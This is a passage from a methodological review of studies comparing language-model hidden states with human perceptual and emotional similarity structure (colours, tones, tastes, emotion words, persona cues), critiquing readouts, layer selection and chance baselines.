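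*Structure Before Collapse* (2026) examines this tension in small artificial languages whose meanings the researchers designed. It compares a model's hidden states with two ideal patterns. In one, texts with similar meanings are close together. In the other, texts with different next tokens are as far apart as possible, whatever they mean. The paper describes the meaning-based pattern as transient but leaves changes from layer to layer for future work. It makes the conflict between the two roles plausible but doesn't show that it explains why Singh and Chopra's maps weaken in late layers.

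The end of the template also matters. Three of Singh and Chopra's templates end on the stimulus, so the last token enters the model as the stored entry for the stimulus's final piece. If a word is a single token, as "afraid" probably is, this entry already contains much of what the model has learned about the word. The mixtures salt-sugar, acid-sugar and quinine-sugar probably share their last token, in which case they start out identical. All 25 tones also start out identical, because their template ends on "Hz".

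Emotion words therefore start with an advantage over tones. Singh and Chopra report that taste peaks earliest in the model, followed by pitch, colour and emotion, but that order may partly reflect the templates. Ending all four templates on the same fixed word would make the comparison fairer.

Last-token reading worked badly for Gemma and Mistral models, so Loyola and colleagues average over all tokens instead, which is called mean pooling. Max pooling, which takes the largest value at each position in the list, gave similar results. Singh and Chopra also use a Gemma model, so a second readout is most important for that model's maps.

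Averaging also has problems, particularly with templates, which Loyola and colleagues did not use for their colour descriptions. In the templated prompt "The description of the color given as #9B081A", the hidden states of the seven words before the code cannot depend on it, so they are the same in every prompt. Including them adds a constant to every average and shrinks the distances further. It makes more sense to average only over the stimulus and any words after it.

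The first token of a text distorts comparisons even more. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that averaging over all tokens gave cosine similarities of about 1.000 for essentially any two words, even random pairs. The first token's values were so large that they dominated the average, and the researchers had to exclude that token.

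Differences in stimulus length can also distort similarity. Averaging the vectors of a stimulus's $n$ tokens preserves their common component in full but shrinks independent variation by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* points out that this makes longer texts look more alike. Llama 3 splits some hex codes into more tokens than others, so averaging could make some colours seem more similar only because their codes have more tokens.

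The choice of readout seems to matter less outside colour. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave captions to Qwen3-14B and compared its hidden states with an image model's representations of the pictures. The average over the prompt's tokens matched the image model about as well as the best single tokens near the end did. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested how well a direction in the hidden states separates texts by sentiment, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaging improved the score by 0.006 to 0.015 in three models, but none of these gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Given such mixed evidence, there is little reason to trust a map that appears with only one readout.

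### Which layer to report

Scoring every layer gives a curve that shows which layer best matches people. Singh and Chopra print these curves, then show the map from the highest-scoring layer. The curve is useful, but its peak overstates the match because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to chance.

In the invented example, there are 24 ways to assign the four colour labels to the model's distances. The correct assignment scores 0.89, and the next best scores 0.66. For a single layer, the correct assignment would score highest by chance 1 time in 24, or about 4% of the time. But if a researcher searched 33 unrelated layers, there would be about a 75% chance of this happening in at least one of them.

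Layers in a real model are related, since each one adds to the hidden state of the layer before. This lowers the 75%, but a lucky match in one layer also tends to carry over to the next few, so a smooth rise and fall across layers is weaker evidence against luck than it looks.

Gröger and colleagues demonstrated the problem with random numbers. The best CKA score between two simulated models with nothing in common was higher when each had 128 layers than when each had two. Their remedy is to shuffle the stimulus labels, apply the same shuffle to every layer, pick the best layer again and record its score. After $K$ shuffles, the probability of a best score at least as high by chance is

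$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles that equal or beat the real best score}}{K+1}.$$

Correcting each layer separately and only then picking the best still gives inflated scores.

The correction weakened the CKA evidence for a well-known earlier finding, that the representations of language models grow more like those of vision models as the language models become more capable. The correlation between CKA similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. With a simpler measure, the share of nearest neighbours that two representations have in common, the correlation stayed near 0.85. A colour study could use this measure by checking what share of each hue's two nearest neighbours in the model are also among its two nearest for people. With 14 colours, the share expected by chance would be 2 in 13, or 15%.

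Singh and Chopra also select the clearest model for each domain for their main figure: Llama-3-8B for colour, Qwen-3-4B for pitch and Gemma-7B for emotion. They print the curves for all four models, so readers can see how typical each example is. They could have chosen the layer on half the stimuli and scored it on the other half, but seven colours leave only 21 pairs.

### Checks against chance and artefacts

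Singh and Chopra use a bootstrap to test whether a few stimuli drive the result. For each layer, they resample the stimuli 1,000 times with replacement, so some appear more than once and others drop out. They recompute the scores each time and report the range that contains the middle 95% of them.

When a stimulus is repeated, *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) leaves out the distance between the stimulus and its copy. That distance is zero for both the model and people, so the two matrices agree on it automatically. With 14 colours, about one entry in 14 is of this kind, which is enough to give two unrelated matrices an average RSA score of about 0.2. Singh and Chopra don't mention excluding these entries. If they kept them, a range just above zero isn't evidence of a match.

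A researcher can test a score against chance by shuffling the stimulus labels. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* calls this the stimulus-label randomisation test. The researcher has to shuffle whole stimuli, not individual pairs, because all the pairs that contain red depend on the same hidden state. Fourteen colours have about 87 billion possible orders, so in practice the researcher uses a few thousand random ones. The test shows whether a match is better than chance but not what causes it, so a match due to similar spelling would also pass.

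Loyola and colleagues also checked both ends of their scale. The score was high when they replaced hidden states with CIELAB coordinates, and close to zero when they used random or shuffled data. Checks like these can catch programming errors. But the human data may limit the maximum score to less than 1. In Marjieh and colleagues' pitch study, the ratings from two halves of the participants correlated at 0.90, so a model that scores about 0.9 already matches the human ratings as well as the two halves match each other.

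Comparisons between datasets need equal numbers of stimuli, since chance levels depend on that number. Loyola and colleagues had 122 Munsell chips, which are standard colour samples, and more than 4,000 English colour descriptions. The match with CIELAB seemed to hold up better in late layers for the chips than for the descriptions. When they repeated the analysis on five random subsets of 122 descriptions, the gap shrank, so sample size had caused part of it, but the decline from the best layer to the last remained.

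Singh and Chopra also redraw their maps with Isomap, a scaling method that links each point to its nearest neighbours and measures distance along the links. If the colours form a curved band, Isomap follows the curve where MDS would cut across it. A ring that appears with both methods is less likely to be an artefact of either. But both methods start from the same hidden states, so Isomap cannot reveal a problem with the choice of token or the spelling of the codes.

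## What prompts for colours, tones and tastes have shown

Research on whether text-only language models organise colours as people do starts with *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021). The study compared how BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA represent 18 colour words with the colours' positions in CIELAB. In these older models, a word's hidden state can draw on the words after it as well as those before. The researchers scored the match with RSA and also trained a linear map from hidden states to CIELAB coordinates. They found a significant match, and warm colours fitted better than cool ones.

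Prompts that contained only the colour word gave weaker agreement with CIELAB than fixed sentences containing the word. For BERT and ELECTRA, the agreement from single-word prompts was near zero when averaged over layers. Larger models matched CIELAB more closely than smaller ones. Baselines made from word counts also partly matched it, so some of the structure may just reflect which words occur together.

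Two studies from 2026 revisit the question using left-to-right models with billions of parameters. Singh and Chopra replace colour words with hex codes and add tones and tastes. Loyola and colleagues use thousands of colour descriptions. Both teams score every layer separately. Singh and Chopra find a clear colour wheel, but Loyola and colleagues conclude that the match with human colour perception is weak.

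### A ring of colours

Singh and Chopra tested Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-7B and Qwen-3-4B. In Llama-3-8B, their clearest example, the map from the best layer is a ring that closely resembles the human colour wheel. Agreement with people grows gradually, peaks in what they call the "early-middle" layers, then weakens. The map from an early layer has only fragments of the right order, and the one from the last layer has lost much of the ring. They plot the scores for each layer but don't list them, so their text doesn't give the peak's exact score or layer.

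In Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-7B, the agreement also has a single peak at an intermediate depth. In Qwen-3-4B, it recovers briefly in the deeper layers, then falls again towards the end. Singh and Chopra say they can't yet explain this rebound. The rebound might also be noise, since the scores depend on only 14 colours. For colour, the paper reports bootstrap ranges only for Llama-3-8B, so a reader can't check whether Qwen's second rise is larger than the uncertainty.

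It is also unclear which codes produced the ring. Marjieh and colleagues list the nearest standard colour name for each of their 14 codes, and these are mostly vivid colours such as aqua, lawn green and amber. The examples that Singh and Chopra print include a dark red and a greyish light blue, which don't seem to belong to that set. If they did use Marjieh and colleagues' codes, the two longest wavelengths may have the same code, because the last two names on the list are both "red". Identical codes produce identical hidden states, so the model would get the similarity of that pair right even if it had learned nothing about colour.

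### An arc of tones

Qwen-3-4B gives the clearest results for pitch. Its early layers put the 25 tones only partly in order, its intermediate layers arrange them along a smooth arc, and its later layers distort the arc. The tones don't form separate clusters. Singh and Chopra take this as evidence that the model represents pitch as a continuous scale.

A model could produce the same arc by ordering the numbers in the prompts by size. Suppose its distance between two tones was one minus the ratio of the lower frequency to the higher. The lowest tone is 261.63 Hz, the middle one 523.25 Hz and the highest 1046.50 Hz. The middle tone would be 0.5 from each end, and the two ends would be 0.75 apart. On a straight line the ends would be 1.0 apart, so an accurate map has to place the tones along an arc.

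The octave would be a better test of knowledge about pitch. People hear two tones an octave apart, where one frequency is double the other, as more similar than their distance on the scale would suggest. Marjieh and colleagues found this increase in similarity at exactly 12 semitones, both in people's ratings and in those of GPT models. A hidden-state study could test whether a model represents 261.63 Hz as closer to 523.25 Hz, the octave above it, than to 493.88 Hz, a semitone below that octave. If the model ordered tones only by the size of the number, 493.88 Hz would be closer. Singh and Chopra drew three-dimensional maps, which could show octaves as turns of a spiral, but they describe only an arc.

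The models do connect these frequencies with notes. In the printed completions, 261.63 Hz is "middle C" and 554.37 Hz is a C sharp, both correct. This knowledge may have little effect on the distances between last-token hidden states, or its effect may not show up in a general comparison with human ratings.

### Ten tastes

Taste gave the weakest results. In Gemma-7B, the map from the best layer arranges the basic tastes and their mixtures in broadly the same way as the human map, and the Procrustes score comparing the two maps is high. But the RSA scores, which compare the similarities between all pairs of tastes, are lower than for the other domains and vary more from layer to layer. The structure appears in early layers and fades quickly.

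Singh and Chopra conclude that the model captures the overall arrangement of tastes but not the finer relations. Unrelated maps of ten items can reach a Procrustes score of nearly 0.4, so a high score at the best of many layers is only limited evidence that the model captures the overall arrangement.

The flavour names are also a problem, because 11 of the 45 pairs share a word, such as "sugar" and "salt-sugar" or "quinine" and "quinine-sugar". Flavours that share a word also share an ingredient, so a model that grouped them by spelling would get part of the taste map right. That would fit the early peak, because shared tokens make hidden states similar from the first layer. Removing the three mixtures would leave only one pair that shares a word, "salt" and "salt-substitute", but the seven remaining flavours form only 21 pairs, which is very few for a reliable score.

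The completions show more knowledge than the pairwise scores do. The models describe MSG as savoury and umami, quinine as bitter and used in tonic water, and the quinine-sugar mixture as a balance of bitter and sweet. The scores may be low partly because the human baseline records which flavours people mistake for one another, and two flavours can both be sweet but easy to tell apart. Taste was also harder than colour or pitch when Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT models for similarity ratings. The best correlation was 0.54 for taste, compared with 0.84 for colour and 0.92 for pitch.

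### Thousands of colour descriptions

Loyola and colleagues studied six models: Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and PaliGemma2-3B, which also takes images. They used three datasets:

- MLMC has 8,521 descriptions in ten languages from a colour-naming study, mostly practical ones such as "dark green".
- M-ColorNames has 21,364 names in six languages that users submitted to a website, many of them figurative, such as "garden's darkest night".
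- The Munsell set has 122 standard colour chips.

Each description was the whole prompt. The researchers averaged the hidden states over its tokens and used CKA to compare the resulting similarities with those in CIELAB.

For the English MLMC descriptions and M-ColorNames, the match with CIELAB peaked between layers 0 and 6, where layer 0 is the input to the first layer, then fell by about 80% by the last layer. The Munsell chips matched CIELAB better and kept more of the match in late layers, partly because the set is so small. The next table compares results for up to 1,000 MLMC descriptions with results for random subsets of 122, the size of the Munsell set.

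| Model | Up to 1,000 descriptions: best layer → last layer | Fall | 122 descriptions: best layer → last layer | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.204 → 0.042 | 79% | 0.257 → 0.091 | 65% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.215 → 0.095 | 56% | 0.254 → 0.169 | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.211 → 0.071 | 66% | 0.240 → 0.140 | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.223 → 0.046 | 79% | 0.242 → 0.103 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 → 0.024 | 88% | 0.202 → 0.079 | 61% |

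The decline appears in all five models at both sample sizes, but it is much smaller with 122 descriptions. Chance is a likely reason. Colours placed at equal distances from each other would score about 0.13 against a perfect ring with 122 colours, but only 0.04 with 1,000. The chance level for real hidden states will differ, but chance could explain much of the match that remains in the last layer for the small subsets. The larger samples probably give a better estimate of the decline, and the subsets are useful mainly for a fair comparison with the Munsell chips.

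The larger Gemma hardly improves on the smaller one at its best layer, whereas Abdou and colleagues found that larger models match better. The Gemma comparison covers only one pair of models, and no model in either 2026 study has more than about nine billion parameters.

### Basic and figurative colour terms

The wording of the descriptions affected the match much more than the choice of model did. In Loyola and colleagues' tests, English MLMC descriptions with one of eleven basic colour terms, such as "red" or "brown", scored between 0.31 and 0.41 at the best layer, while those without one, such as "shark skin", scored between 0.07 and 0.10. The researchers describe this as a three- to fourfold advantage. By the last layer, it had shrunk to two- to threefold in most models.

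The same researchers had seen a similar effect in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (2023), where the match held for plain single-word colour names but dropped considerably for subjective and abstract ones. The researchers suggest that basic terms anchor a description to a familiar colour category. To separate this explanation from the effect of shared words, one could compare only descriptions that use different basic terms, and test whether those with "red" are closer to those with "orange" than to those with "green".

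Loyola and colleagues also compared descriptions of the same colours in different languages. Agreement between languages, measured by CKA, ranged from 0.56 to 0.71 at the input and from 0.29 to 0.56 at the last layer. They conclude that the models share a colour geometry across languages, but that it reflects how languages name colours rather than how people see them. These scores may overstate the agreement, because CKA's chance level is higher when both sets of representations have thousands of dimensions, and some of the samples are small (164 descriptions in Portuguese and 200 in Russian).

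### Does the geometry predict performance?

Loyola and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the models' hidden states for six colour tasks. The classifiers did best at telling warm colours from cool ones, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy peaked at 96.7% for Mistral-7B at layer 6, 95.0% for Llama-3.1-8B at layer 4 and 90.8% for Qwen2.5-7B at layer 2, then declined towards the last layer. So even when the overall match with CIELAB is only about 0.2, a simple classifier can recover a broad colour distinction with over 90% accuracy. However, a classifier could do well just by learning that words like "red" and "orange" are warm and words like "blue" and "green" are cool.

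Loyola and colleagues go further and claim that the geometry predicts task performance. They say that Mistral's accuracy peaks at the same layer as its match with CIELAB, but in most of their tables Mistral's best match is at layer 0. They also highlight a correlation of 0.70 (p = 0.035) between the CKA score and warm/cool accuracy across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. A correlation of that size would have that p-value with about nine data points, so they apparently used only about nine layers.

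This was one of 120 correlations between four measures of geometry and five tasks. Only 15 of them (12.5%) were significant, and about six would be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The average absolute correlation was 0.38, while random data with nine layers would give about 0.29. Geometry and performance may be related, but the evidence is weak.

They also report that the match is better in layers whose hidden states vary in many directions, as measured by "effective rank", with correlations from 0.76 to almost 1. They suggest that late layers lose colour structure because their hidden states become compressed into fewer directions. But chance agreement in CKA also rises with the number of directions, especially in small samples. In all six models, the correlation was highest for the Munsell chips, the smallest dataset, as expected if chance agreement contributed to it.

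### Why the two studies disagree

The stimuli probably explain most of the difference. Unlike a hex code, a description often doesn't specify a single colour. M-ColorNames includes "petite amie", French for "girlfriend", and nobody could work out the intended colour from that name. If two people use the word "green" for different shades, the model receives the same text for both and must produce the same hidden states, although the shades are some distance apart in CIELAB. A perfect score is therefore impossible. Loyola and colleagues don't report how well people could judge colour similarity from the descriptions alone, so it is hard to say how low a score of 0.2 is.

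Descriptions also differ in many ways unrelated to colour. "Shark skin" and "dull teal" differ in topic and grammar, which affects the distance between their hidden states. Singh and Chopra keep the template fixed and change only the code, which reduces unrelated variation, although the codes still differ in spelling. The fourfold effect of basic colour terms is the strongest evidence that stimuli matter, because Loyola and colleagues found it with the same models, readout and metric.

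Singh and Chopra test little besides hue, whereas Loyola and colleagues include light, dark and greyish colours. This difference matters less than one might expect. A model that arranged hues perfectly but ignored lightness would still have a CKA score of about 0.82, if the colours varied equally in each of CIELAB's three directions and similarities were measured with plain dot products. Poor knowledge of lightness therefore can't by itself bring the score down to 0.2.

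The difference in readout doesn't explain the disagreement well. When Loyola and colleagues read only the last token, as Singh and Chopra do, the best score for Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 0.211 to 0.237. The best scores for the two Gemma models fell sharply, so this readout should have made the colour ring harder to find in Singh and Chopra's Gemma-7B, yet they report a clear peak for it. Gemma-7B is from an earlier generation than the other two Gemma models, and the template may also have helped.

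The conclusions may be closer than the metrics make them seem. A visible ring on a map of 14 colours requires only a few broad relations to be right, while CKA uses all the similarities among hundreds or thousands of descriptions. An RSA score of 0.2 also doesn't mean the same thing as a CKA score of 0.2. Loyola and colleagues also calculated Spearman correlations between the two sets of distances, which would be closer to Singh and Chopra's RSA, but they don't list the values.

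The human reference is the hardest factor to assess. Singh and Chopra use people's similarity ratings, and Loyola and colleagues use a formula for colour differences in CIELAB. Both should arrange 14 strong hues roughly in a ring, so swapping one for the other would probably change little. The choice could matter more for a large set of everyday colours, because people also group colours into categories with gradual boundaries.

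In *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) tested whether image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers, agree with human colour categories beyond what distance in CIELAB explains. They compared eleven encoders with a model of 86 overlapping colour categories fitted to a survey of 2,496 people. OpenCLIP-L had a rank correlation of 0.44 with these categories, which fell to about zero after they controlled for CIELAB distance. For MAE-large, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.47. The same control would directly test Loyola and colleagues' claim about language models. If those models mainly learn how people name colours, they should agree with the human categories in ways that CIELAB distance doesn't explain.

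### The rise and fall across layers

Both 2026 studies find that colour structure weakens towards the output, but they differ on the early layers. For hex codes, Singh and Chopra find little order there. For colour descriptions, Loyola and colleagues write in their abstract that the match peaks in intermediate layers, but in their tables, the match with averaging mostly peaks at layer 0 or 1.

The difference makes sense because the token "red" has a stored entry that already reflects how people use the word, while the separate digits of #9B081A don't identify a colour until the model combines them. Descriptions without a basic colour term should fall in between. Their best match came at layer 3 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and at layer 6 in Gemma-2-9B, later than for descriptions with a basic term. The exception was Mistral-7B, where it came at layer 27. All these scores are below 0.1, so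 the exact layers may not mean much.

The readout can also move the peak. In Llama-3.1-8B, reading the last token moved it from layer 0 to layer 3. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) found a similar effect outside colour. Across eight models and 5,000 nouns, it compared the similarities among a model's hidden states with those implied by the model's own word choices. The agreement peaked in early to middle layers when the prompts focused on a word's meaning, and later when a word's hidden states were averaged over many natural sentences. The peak layer therefore depends on the model, stimulus, prompt and readout, so it doesn't identify a fixed place where a model stores colour.

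Both teams attribute the later decline to the model's task, since late layers prepare to predict the next token. Igali and Shamoi provide some indirect support for this explanation. In image encoders trained to match pictures with text, agreement with human colour categories declined steadily from input to output. It didn't decline in masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in missing parts of a picture and so have to get its colours right. But the decline also occurred in DINOv2, which learns from images alone, so it isn't specific to training with language. The encoders also differ in training data and size, so the comparison can't show that the training task was the cause.

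## What short descriptions of people have shown

Singh and Chopra's templates for colour, pitch and taste present things that people perceive, while their emotion template, "Describe the person who is feeling", presents a state of mind. In Gemma-7B, their clearest example for emotion, the map from the best layer resembles the human arrangement of feelings. Agreement with people then stays fairly stable through the later layers, where the colours no longer form a ring. Judging this result requires knowing what the human arrangement consists of and how much the template contributes.

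### From ratings of feelings to distances

Psychologists often describe feelings by their valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant they are, and their arousal, which is how activated or agitated the person is. Fear has low valence and high arousal, while contentment has high valence and low arousal. In 1980 James Russell proposed that emotions form a circle around a neutral centre. Choi and Weber (2026) explain in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* that psychologists increasingly prefer a V-shaped layout, because strong feelings, pleasant or unpleasant, tend to involve more arousal than mild ones. Neutral states are at the point of the V, and pleasant and unpleasant feelings form its two arms.

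Singh and Chopra's human baseline uses word ratings from ANEW, a 1999 database. The ratings also cover dominance, or how much in control a person feels, which helps separate anger from fear. The distance between two words, such as "afraid" and "tense", is the cosine distance between their ratings, because nobody compared the words directly.

For example, suppose people rated "afraid" 2 for valence, 7 for arousal and 3 for dominance; "tense" 3, 7 and 4; and "satisfied" 8, 5 and 7. The next table gives the cosine distances between these invented ratings, before and after subtracting 5, the midpoint of the scale.

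| Pair | Raw ratings | Midpoint subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| afraid–tense | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| tense–satisfied | 0.14 | 1.74 |
| afraid–satisfied | 0.22 | 1.87 |

The pairs are in the same order in both columns, so an RSA score would not change. With more words, the order can change. A map drawn from the raw ratings would look different even if the order stayed the same.

Three ratings also miss much of what distinguishes one emotion from another. Envy and embarrassment might receive nearly the same ratings, although people rarely confuse them. A model that separated them would then get a lower score for a distinction that people also make. Singh and Chopra's text doesn't list the emotion words or say how many there were, so readers can't work out the score expected by chance.

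### What "describe the person" adds

The template prompts the model to describe a person, and the printed completions are mostly about bodies and behaviour. The completions for "afraid" include "muscles are tense, breathing is shallow and quick, heart is pounding". Those for "satisfied" include a relaxed posture and steady breathing, and those for "tense" include tight muscles, restlessness and racing thoughts.

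Fast breathing and tight muscles are signs of arousal, so a template about the person may make arousal more prominent than one about the word's meaning or the feeling's possible cause. It may also bring "afraid" and "tense" closer together, since the same physical description fits both. Singh and Chopra didn't compare templates, but one could do so by adding prompts such as "The meaning of the word afraid" and checking whether arousal still explains as much of the distances.

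The completions only suggest what the hidden states contain. In their method section, Singh and Chopra say they read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. But in one sentence of their appendix, they say they extract the representations from the completions. If they did, the emotion map would partly reflect words the model wrote, such as "calm" and "on edge". The method section is more specific and is probably right.

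The template might also explain why the emotion structure lasts. It ends with an emotion word, which needs no decoding, unlike a hex code. It is also phrased as a request, so the model needs the emotion to continue the text. The colour template is only a noun phrase, although a good continuation would need the colour too. Research on longer texts offers some evidence about both the emotion structure and the effect of phrasing the prompt as a request.

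### A V-shaped map from Reddit comments

Choi and Weber started from comments instead of emotion words. They used GoEmotions, a dataset of about 58,000 English Reddit comments that human raters labelled as neutral or with emotions from a set of 27. In each prompt, they told the model to choose one emotion from a shuffled list, then gave the comment. At each layer of Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, they averaged the hidden states over the whole prompt.

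They kept only comments for which the model chose the same label as the human raters. Gemma matched the raters on about 19% of comments and Mistral on 14%, compared with under 4% for random guessing among 28 labels. They then dropped emotions with fewer than 100 matching comments, which left 20 emotions for Gemma and 16 for Mistral.

For each pair of emotions, the researchers trained a classifier to tell the two sets of hidden states apart and used its accuracy on new comments as the distance between the emotions. If the classifiers separated joy from anger 98% of the time and joy from love 85% of the time, joy would be further from anger than from love. The researchers then used multidimensional scaling to turn these distances into a map for each layer.

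The maps show the V, with neutral near the point and pleasant and unpleasant emotions on separate arms. To test the match, Choi and Weber rotated and scaled each map to fit the ANEW ratings for valence and arousal, then repeated this 2,000 times with shuffled labels. The match was better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32, including its last 14. In a repeat with the much larger LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, 34 of 80 layers beat chance, mostly late ones. At the usual 5% threshold, about two layers would pass by luck in each of the smaller models and four in the larger one. Neighbouring layers aren't independent, but Gemma's result is unlikely to be luck.

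Valence and arousal still account for only part of the structure. Choi and Weber measured how many directions the distances spread over with the participation ratio,

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the amount of variation along direction $k$. If 20 emotions were all equally far apart, they would fill 19 directions evenly and the ratio would be 19. For Gemma it was about 17. A flat map of 20 equally distant items shows only two nineteenths of the variation, or 11%, and Gemma's map can't show a great deal more.

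The distance measure is part of the reason. Gemma's classifiers averaged over 90% accuracy at every layer, and accuracy can't exceed 100%, so most distances fell within a narrow range. When Choi and Weber instead used the cosine distance between each emotion's average hidden state, the match with ANEW was significant across all layers. The V therefore doesn't depend on the classifiers. However, the wording of the comments may have contributed to it, because people who express gratitude often write "thanks" and amused people often write "lol".

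When the model chose a different label from the raters, the hidden states for the comment lay closer to the boundary between the two emotions than those for correctly labelled comments. In early layers they were slightly nearer the raters' label, and in late layers slightly nearer the model's. A second classifier, which used distances from the boundary to predict whether the model's label was right, was correct 77.6% of the time for Gemma. Always predicting an error would have been correct 69.4% of the time, so the distances carry some information about mistakes, but not much.

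Other studies also find valence and arousal but differ on the shape they form. Choi and Weber report that the main direction of variation in Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion patterns from Claude Sonnet 4.5 correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of valence, and the next at 0.66 with arousal. They also describe a 2026 study in which Sun and colleagues used the same Reddit comments and found a circle in Llama and Qwen models. Sun and colleagues fitted their two axes to valence and arousal with regression, which may explain why they found a circle rather than a V. The distinction between pleasant and unpleasant feelings is the most consistent finding across these studies.

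### Emotion directions that carry over between datasets

Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, tried to explain why one earlier study had found emotion information mainly in early layers and another in intermediate ones. They suspected that the studies' different prompts and datasets were the cause. They tested five Llama and Gemma models on tweets, dialogues, short scenarios written by a language model, and people's accounts of emotional events. They also used a version of these accounts with the emotion words masked.

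They trained classifiers to predict one of six emotions from the last token's hidden state. The next table gives the classifiers' accuracy on tweets with Llama-3.1-8B. Always choosing the most common label would score 35%.

| Wording around the tweet | Best layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| none | 57% | 54% |
| short question about the emotion | 81% | 79% |
| longer request for the emotion | 58% | 56% |
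| question with two worked examples | 78% | 75% |

Maheswaran and Desarkar conclude that asking for the emotion keeps it available up to the last layer, because the model needs it to predict the next word. The difference between no instruction and the short question supports this explanation, which would also fit the persistence of Singh and Chopra's emotion map. But the longer request hardly helped, even though it also asks for the emotion. Maheswaran and Desarkar included it to show that length alone didn't explain the benefit of the worked examples. It also shows that two instructions with nearly the same meaning can produce results 23 percentage points apart. The smallest Llama model gave almost identical results, so this is unlikely to be a fluke of one model. A single template is therefore weak evidence that emotion generally outlasts colour.

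Masking the emotion words in people's accounts lowered last-layer accuracy with the short question from 81% to 70%. Guessing would score about 17%, so the model's hidden states still contain a good deal of information about emotions that the text only implies.

In their next experiment, Maheswaran and Desarkar looked for a direction in the hidden states for each emotion. For anger, they paired texts that express anger with texts that express something else and subtracted one text's hidden state from the other's. They took the direction along which these differences varied most as the anger direction. They then tested whether the angry text in a pair lay further along this direction than the other text, which would happen half the time by chance.

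The directions from the model-written scenarios worked about as well on the other datasets as the directions from those datasets. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer, averaged over six emotions (five for tweets).

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B: own → borrowed | Gemma-2-9B: own → borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| accounts of events | 93% → 93% | 94% → 95% |
| accounts, emotion words masked | 92% → 93% | 93% → 94% |
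| dialogues | 88% → 89% | 93% → 93% |
| tweets | 75% → 79% | 76% → 77% |

The comparison favors each dataset's own directions, because the researchers tested them on re-paired texts from the same data they had used to find them. The borrowed directions still matched or slightly beat the dataset's own in most cases. Choosing the best layer for each emotion raises the figures in both columns somewhat.

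It is less clear what the datasets have in common. Every prompt asked for the emotion and ended with "Answer:", so the last token's hidden state came just before the model would produce a word such as "anger". Two datasets could share an anger direction simply because both led the model towards the same answer. The results by layer fit this explanation. The best accuracies mostly came from the later layers, and the directions from different datasets became similar only from the middle layers onwards. In Gemma's early layers, some were even opposed.

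Minimal prompts could help to settle this. One test would compare the hidden states for "Describe the person who is feeling afraid" with those for the same prompt with "satisfied" in place of "afraid". If the difference lay along the fear direction from the scenarios, that direction would not depend on a request to name the emotion. Neither team ran this test. Choi and Weber did add classifier directions to hidden states and changed the tone of the generated text, which is relevant to whether a model uses such directions.

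A reliable direction for six basic emotions also doesn't guarantee good answers about harder cases. Maheswaran and Desarkar gave the models 200 scenarios with mixed or changing emotions and six answers to choose from. Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly 26.5% of the time, or 42.5% when prompted to reason step by step. Gemma-2-9B scored 43.5%, or 45.5% with step-by-step reasoning.

### Short cues about who a person is

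A prompt can also describe a person by traits or background, such as a name, a racial group, a dialect, or an age and occupation. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) studied this with statements that express a person's character or views, such as "Lively, adventurous, willing to take risks" for extraversion. They covered 14 personality traits, ethical theories and political positions, with 300 statements that fitted each one and 300 that didn't.

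In three 32-layer models, the last token's hidden states clearly separated the two sets of statements only in the final third of the layers, and most clearly in the last layers. Colour structure is already fading at that depth. This difference may come from the stimuli, because a statement about risk-taking implies extraversion without naming it, and the model has to process the whole sentence first. But the statements also differ in wording, and a late layer might separate them by what text is likely to follow. In Llama 3's last layer, more hidden-state values were uniquely associated with political positions than with ethical theories, which overlapped more with one another.

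Many studies give the model only a name or a group label, without the statement, and attribute differences in its answers to race or gender. In *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether different cues for the same group lead to the same conclusion. A measure has construct validity if it measures the concept that researchers claim it does. If these cues meet that standard, two cues for the same group should have similar effects, and cues for different groups should have distinguishable effects.

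They compared four kinds of cue, for Black and White and male and female users in the United States:

- A name, in a note before the question that the user's name is, for example, Tyrone. The names came from three lists, each with 50 names for every combination of race and gender.
- A stated group, in a similar note that the user is a Black male, for example. There were 23 versions.
- A dialect. GPT-5 nano translated the question into African American Vernacular English, and a native speaker reviewed the results.
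- A dialogue history, meaning an earlier conversation between a model and a person from the group. These came from two collections.

A request for advice followed the cue. The requests were 4,440 questions about whether to seek medical care, 5,000 about what salary to ask for and 5,000 about whether some treatment was illegal. Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2 had to answer with yes, no or a dollar amount. Only the cue varied, so the researchers didn't need to know the right answer.

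For each question $p$, they calculated how much a cue shifted the average answer:

$$\Delta_{\text{cue}}(p) = \bar y_{\text{cue}}(p) - \bar y_{\text{no cue}}(p)$$

They then correlated the shifts from two cues across all questions. For race, the averages over models and tasks were as follows.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| same group, two lists of names | 0.99 |
| same group, two collections of dialogues | 0.92 |
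| same group, name and stated group | 0.84 |
| same group, dialogue history and other cues | about 0.7 |
| same group, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Black and White, same kind of cue | 0.98 |

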